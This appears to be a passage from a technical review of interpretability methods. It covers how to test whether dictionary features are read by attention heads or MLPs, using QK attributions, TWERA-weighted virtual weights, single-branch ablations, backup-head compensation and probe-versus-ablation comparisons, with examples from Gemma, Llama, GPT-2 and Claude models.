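A feature counts toward these shares if it qualifies in just one head, and the definition allows the MLP to read it too, so the shares do not show that half of Gemma's features belong to attention. Each head has few specialists on average. Still, the measure seems to reflect the model's structure. In both Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, which matches the alternation between layers that attend to a local window and layers that attend to the full text. Llama's layers do not alternate this way, and its specialist counts do not show the two-layer pattern.

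Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's low shares come partly from its larger dictionary, which has 32,768 features to Gemma 2 9B's 16,384. A larger dictionary makes each feature compete with more others in the simulated softmax, and it may split one role among several features. They illustrate the splitting with two features that each carry a fraction of the same direction, so each gets a fraction of the score. But that derivation omits normalisation, and their method normalises each direction first, which would undo the scaling.

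Splitting can still lower the score if the new features point in different directions. Suppose a feature has a score of 13 with one key feature and 0 with the other 16,383, which gives that key feature a weight of about 96%. If two perpendicular features of equal length replace the original, each has a component of about 0.71 along the original direction after normalisation. If the head doesn't respond to the rest of either feature, the score drops to about 9.2 and the weight to about 37%. Neither new feature would qualify as a specialist, even though the model hasn't changed.

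To check the weights against behaviour, Liu and Deng removed specialists from the residual stream and measured the attention of the relevant head in the next layer. They compared each specialist with a non-specialist active on the same token and with a decoder direction of nearly the same length. Across 18 tests of query specialists, the median KL divergence between the original and altered attention rows ranged from 0.010 to 0.246 for specialists and from 0.00004 to 0.0017 for the comparison features. The specialist had the larger effect in 93–100% of pairs. For key hubs, the effect on attention from later tokens was typically 9 to 37 times that of the comparison feature.

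The comparison may exaggerate these ratios. Removing a feature subtracts its direction multiplied by its activation, and Liu and Deng describe matching only the directions. They also chose the texts on which the specialist was most active, so they probably removed a longer vector for the specialist than for its partner. For small changes, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change. An activation ten times as large could therefore produce a ratio of about 100, typical of their query tests, even if the head reads both directions equally well.

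Liu and Deng do not project features into the MLP. A similar measure for the MLP would be the length of $W_{\text{in}}\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$ divided by its average length for random directions, where $W_{\text{in}}$ is the MLP's first matrix. A feature with a ratio of 3 would move the neurons' inputs three times as far as random directions of the same length do on average. Each feature could then have one reading strength for attention and another for the MLP, but the two would not be on the same scale.

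### What the weights leave out

Weights show how a branch would respond to a feature but not how often the feature is active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that this matters in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, they trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help approximate the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight $V_{ij}$ between two features measures how strongly the later feature's encoder responds to what the earlier feature writes. For a feature that makes an 18-layer model name a game, many of the strongest virtual weights were with features that had no clear connection to games.

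The cause is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the earlier feature $i$ is when the later feature $j$ is active:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

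Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are activations, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. A virtual weight of 4 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.5 becomes 1.5 if the earlier feature's activation averages 3 when weighted by the later feature's activation. Many more of the game feature's top connections made sense after this correction. But TWERA gives some tiny virtual weights large values, and it handles inhibition poorly.

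The same idea could improve a weight-based test of attention. The score $s_{ij}$ would count only to the extent that feature $i$ is active on a token and feature $j$ is active on an earlier token of the same text. Without this correction, a feature could qualify as a query specialist because of its score with a key feature that is never active earlier in the same text.

Normalisation causes a smaller problem. The model divides each vector by a length that depends on all of its components, whereas Liu and Deng normalise each feature separately. When they left out this separate normalisation in 128 heads of Gemma 2 9B, the ranking of features barely changed, with average rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.99. This makes the ranking more credible, but it doesn't show whether the ranking holds under the normalisation the model applies to real text.

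Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 also use rotary position embeddings, which the formula for $s_{ij}$ omits. Without the rotation, the score describes two features at the same position, and a head that attends ten tokens back could rank the feature pairs differently. The method also covers only the next layer, so it misses features that only heads in later layers use.

### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

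Attribution takes the activations on a specific text into account. A dictionary writes the residual vector at position $t$ as active features, a constant $b$ and a reconstruction error $\varepsilon_t$:

$$x_t=\sum_i f_i(t)\,d_i+b+\varepsilon_t$$

The attention score is linear in the querying token's vector and linear in the attended token's vector. Substituting the sum for each vector therefore splits the score exactly. With $W=W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ and normalisation set aside,

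$$S_{t,s}=\sum_{i,j} f_i(t)f_j(s)\,d_i^\top W d_j+\text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions. If the model normalises the vectors first, they replace the normalisation with a linear approximation for the given text. The table shows an invented example for an induction head's score between the second "Maria" and "phoned".

| Part of the vector at "Maria" | Features at "phoned" | Constant at "phoned" | Error at "phoned" |
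|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Constant | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Error | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The entries sum to 4.0. Most of the 2.6 could come from the repeated-name feature and the "follows a name" feature. The middle column is the same for every earlier token, apart from normalisation, so the softmax cancels it. The entries involving an error sum to 0.9, which multiplies the odds of attending to "phoned" by about 2.5. If they were much larger, the features would not explain why the head attends there, even though the sum would still be exact.

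Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Heads attended to the right option partly because a "correct answer" feature on that option interacted with features on the last token. The same feature interacted with the constant term on the query side, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. The researchers could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

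Attribution explains individual attention scores, not the whole attention pattern. A token can receive little attention because another token's score is high. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the most important of these inhibitory effects, though they can inspect the attributions for all the other tokens by hand.

Attribution graphs, which trace influence from a prompt to the model's output, have often left out how features affect attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed so that the remaining effects between features are linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does the same and notes that the resulting direct effects are exact but exclude any influence on the patterns. A feature that matters only by directing attention is therefore assigned no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happened when their model completed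 "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affected where heads attended.

He and colleagues combined pairwise attributions with their sparse attention layers and transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered a clear induction circuit, but the model was too limited to show much else. Larger models are now easier to examine this way. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that lists the main query and key features behind attention in Qwen3-1.7B.

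An exact decomposition can still have many terms. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that it took more than forty GPT-2 heads to account for 80% of the attribution. After further training made the model's attention sparse, five heads were enough. A feature's role in an ordinary model may therefore be spread over many heads, each with a small effect.

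The answer also depends on the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M from different random seeds and tried to reconstruct one run's attribution graph from another's. Matching features one to one gave a score of 0.22, where 1 is perfect. Allowing several features from one run to represent a single feature from the other raised the score to 0.57. This is reason to test groups of related features and to repeat the analysis with another dictionary before labeling a single feature.

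### Removing a feature from one branch's input

Attributions predict the effects of interventions reasonably well. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in their graphs and the effect of removing the first feature. Testing whether a particular branch uses a feature requires a more specific intervention that removes the feature only from that branch's input.

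No paper seems to set out such a test for both attention and the MLP. The closest precedent for attention comes from Kamath and colleagues, who edited features only where selected heads compute their queries and keys. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. When they added a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" feature on the query side, the first kind of head attended less to "banana", the second kind attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

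A single-branch ablation can extend this approach to the MLP. For a feature $i$ from a dictionary trained on $x_t$, the attention run subtracts the feature at every position before attention reads the stream:

$$x^-_t=x_t-f_i(t)\,d_i,\qquad a^-_t=\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x^-))_t$$

$$x'_{t,\text{attention}}=x_t+a^-_t+\mathrm{MLP}(u_t)$$

The MLP still receives its original input $u_t$, so it can't react to the altered attention output. The MLP run leaves attention alone and subtracts the feature afterwards:

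$$x'_{t,\text{MLP}}=x_t+a_t+\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(m_t-f_i(t)\,d_i)\big)$$

In both runs the feature stays in the residual stream, where later layers can read it. Subtracting the feature from the true vector keeps the reconstruction error in place. Running the model on the dictionary's reconstruction would mix the effect of removing the feature with the effect of losing everything the dictionary misses. In a parallel layer, attention and the MLP both read $x_t$, so the researcher subtracts the feature from one branch's copy at a time.

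The attention run can be split in two. Removing the feature only from the queries and keys tests whether it affects where heads attend, and removing it only from the values tests whether heads move it to other positions. An attention-pattern probe concerns only queries and keys, so comparing its result with the effect of removing the feature from all three could be misleading.

The experimenter must also choose whether to recalculate the vector's length for normalisation after removing the feature. Recalculating it slightly rescales the rest of the vector, but shows what would happen if the feature were absent. Keeping the original length isolates the feature's direction, so a feature that no query or key matrix reads has exactly zero effect on the patterns. The two versions should usually agree, and a large gap would mean that the effect comes mostly from rescaling.

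The researcher then measures the KL divergence between the original and altered attention rows, the change in the MLP's output, and the rise in next-token loss. Only the loss can be compared directly between branches. In an example with invented numbers, removing the repeated-name feature from attention's input at the second "Maria" cuts the induction head's weight on "phoned" from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Measurement | Repeated-name feature | Random direction |
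|---|---|---|
| Removed from attention: KL divergence of the row | 0.38 nats | 0.0008 nats |
| Removed from attention: rise in loss | 0.150 nats | 0.002 nats |
| Removed from the MLP: relative change in MLP output | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Removed from the MLP: rise in loss | 0.003 nats | 0.002 nats |

In this example, attention uses the feature, but the MLP responds to it little more than to a random direction. If this result held across many texts, it would support calling the feature attention-specific in this layer.

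The random vector should have the same length as the whole vector removed, $f_i(t)\,d_i$, and the test should average over many random draws. But this control is weak, because a trained model's weights probably respond more to directions along which its activations often vary than to random ones. A second control could remove another feature that is active on the same token, scaled to the same length. This would also correct the likely mismatch in Liu and Deng's comparison.

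### Backups and unnatural activations

A model can compensate for an ablation, which masks the ablation's effect. Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3–10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to change its predictions about an aunt's name. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it.

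*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides this compensation into parts. When ten heads that retrieve information were ablated in GPT-2 XL, other components restored 0.97 logits (a logit is the model's raw score for a next token). Changes in the remaining heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 of this. The rest came from the final normalisation and from heads that normally suppress the answer but now suppressed it less.

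Some of this apparent repair may not be a reaction to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that certain heads always suppress the model's top answer, even in an undamaged model. When an ablation weakens the main signal, the suppression weakens too, which can look like repair.

A small rise in loss after an intervention is poor evidence that a branch doesn't use a feature, because other parts of the model can compensate. The attention pattern and the MLP's output are safer measurements. Freezing later attention patterns can also show how much of this compensation depends on other heads changing where they attend.

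Backups can also go undetected until the main component is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely separates the backups from other heads, with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the three main heads for the task are removed first, the AUC rises to 0.94. The equivalent test for features would first remove the repeated-name feature and then look for features whose removal has become more damaging. If one exists, the two should be ablated together.

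An ablation can also have an effect merely because it gives the branch an input it never normally receives. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* shows that replacing an activation with zero or with its average over a dataset can push it outside the model's normal range. Zero is a more normal value for a sparse feature than for most activations, since the feature is off on most tokens. But the model would still rarely, if ever, encounter a second "Maria" without the repeated-name feature. Removing a group of features at once makes this problem worse because the subtracted vector is longer.

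One check is to scale the feature to 75%, 50% and 25% of its activation before removing it completely. If the branch uses the feature, the effect should usually start within the range of activations found in real text. If nothing changes until the feature is nearly gone, where the head attends may depend on a threshold, or the altered vector may have left the normal range. Replacing the activation with one from a similar sentence in which no name repeats can help distinguish these explanations.

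### Features that are readable but not used

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that are both active on the word "green" and both directly promote words related to green. Suppressing one feature changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

The features' downstream connections explained the difference. Goel and colleagues ranked these connections with TWERA and found that the feature that had seemed inactive mainly connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, while the other connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the seemingly inactive feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. A feature with no effect on one prompt can therefore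 be important on another, so an ablation has to include texts where the feature's suspected role matters.

They also tested whether downstream connections help predict which feature will change a model's answer. They collected ten groups of three to five similar features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group affected the model's answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

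| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Without the connections, the ranking was only a little better than chance. Adding them improved it, but the size of the improvement is uncertain with only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. TWERA covers only direct connections through the residual stream to later transcoder features, which approximate MLPs. A feature that mainly affects where the model attends could therefore have a strong effect but unremarkable TWERA connections.

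*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examines whether Mistral-7B represents the opinions of 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and whether its answers depend on those representations. The paper separates three properties that researchers often treat as one. Information about a group's opinions is readable if a probe can extract it. The representation is faithful if groups with similar survey answers have similar internal vectors. The model uses the information if changing it changes the model's answers in the expected direction.

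A linear probe on a single attention head produced predictions 21–31% closer to real survey results than the model's own answers. The arrangement of groups was also fairly faithful at some locations in the model, with correlations of up to 0.63 on data not used to choose the location. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their total error on average.

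To test more directly whether the model uses these representations, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in layer 11, at the word that identifies the group, with those from another group's prompt. The effect was clearest for combinations of race and political ideology ($p=0.002$), although their representation was among the least faithful, with a correlation of 0.30. Combinations of education and income had a correlation of 0.58 but showed no clear effect. Replacing a single head that represented the groups well never had a reliable effect in the right direction. For race and religion, it moved the answers slightly the wrong way on average, and in all 12 pairs of groups tested it did worse than replacing randomly chosen heads.

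These results separate faithfulness from use in one model, but they don't establish how the two are related in general. Robbani ran the causal tests only on Mistral-7B, with 12 pairs of groups for each of six combinations of attributes. When the tests covered every layer, no combination had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of layers tried.

The interpretation of the probe result also depends on the baseline. For age and political party, the probe's average error was 0.211, while averaging other groups' real answers to the same question gave an error of 0.133. The probe had learned something about the questions but very little about which groups would differ on each one. An attention-pattern probe could likewise learn little more than a head's average attention pattern.

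Attribution graphs normally explain the model's score for a next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead uses them to trace which features raise a linear probe's score. Comparing the two graphs for the same prompt could reveal features that make a concept easy to detect but contribute little to the model's prediction.

### Combining a probe result with an ablation result

For each branch, a researcher can test whether a feature improves the relevant probe over the baselines described earlier, and whether removing the feature from the branch's input has a larger effect than the controls do. Both tests should use the same texts.

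| Feature improves the probe | Removing it changes the branch | What this supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The branch uses the feature, which carries information about the target in a form the probe can extract | Whether the other branch uses it too |
| Yes | No | The feature is readable, with no sign that the branch uses it | Whether another feature substitutes for it |
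| No | Yes | The branch uses something that the probe misses or cannot represent | Whether the effect comes from values, a small but amplified component, or an unnatural input |
| No | No | There is no evidence that the branch uses the feature in this layer | Whether the feature was active often enough to test |

Even when the probe and the ablation agree, they show only that the branch uses the feature. To show that the feature is specific to that branch, an experiment must also remove it from the other branch's input and find little effect. In the crossed design, this means ablating each feature group from each branch's input separately, which gives four effects to compare with the four probe scores.

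The MLP-input probe is especially likely to give a good score to a feature whose ablation has no effect, because it gives a good score to any large component of the residual stream. With the attention-pattern probe, this might happen because the feature always occurs with the one that the head reads. The head might also read two features, either of which is enough to draw nearly all of its attention to a token. Suppose each adds 5 to the attention score of "phoned", and the other tokens together have the weight of a single token with a score of 0. Removing one feature lowers the weight on "phoned" only from 99.995% to 99.3%, but removing both lowers it to 50%.

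A feature can also affect the MLP while barely helping the probe, if the MLP amplifies a small component. In GPT-2 small, a component of length 0.5 accounts for only about 0.03% of the normalised vector's squared length, so a probe does almost as well without it. If the MLP's first matrix multiplies it by 8, removing it still changes the neurons' input by a vector of length 4. The weighted reconstruction error should detect such a feature. If removing a feature affects attention's output but including it doesn't improve the pattern probe, the heads may be moving the feature as a value. Ablating the values separately can confirm this.

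When neither test finds an effect, the strength of the conclusion depends on how sensitive both tests were. A rare feature may be active too few times in the test texts to rule out a moderate effect. A control would show whether the experiment could have detected such an effect: run the same tests on a feature that the branch is known to use, after thinning out its activations until it is equally rare.
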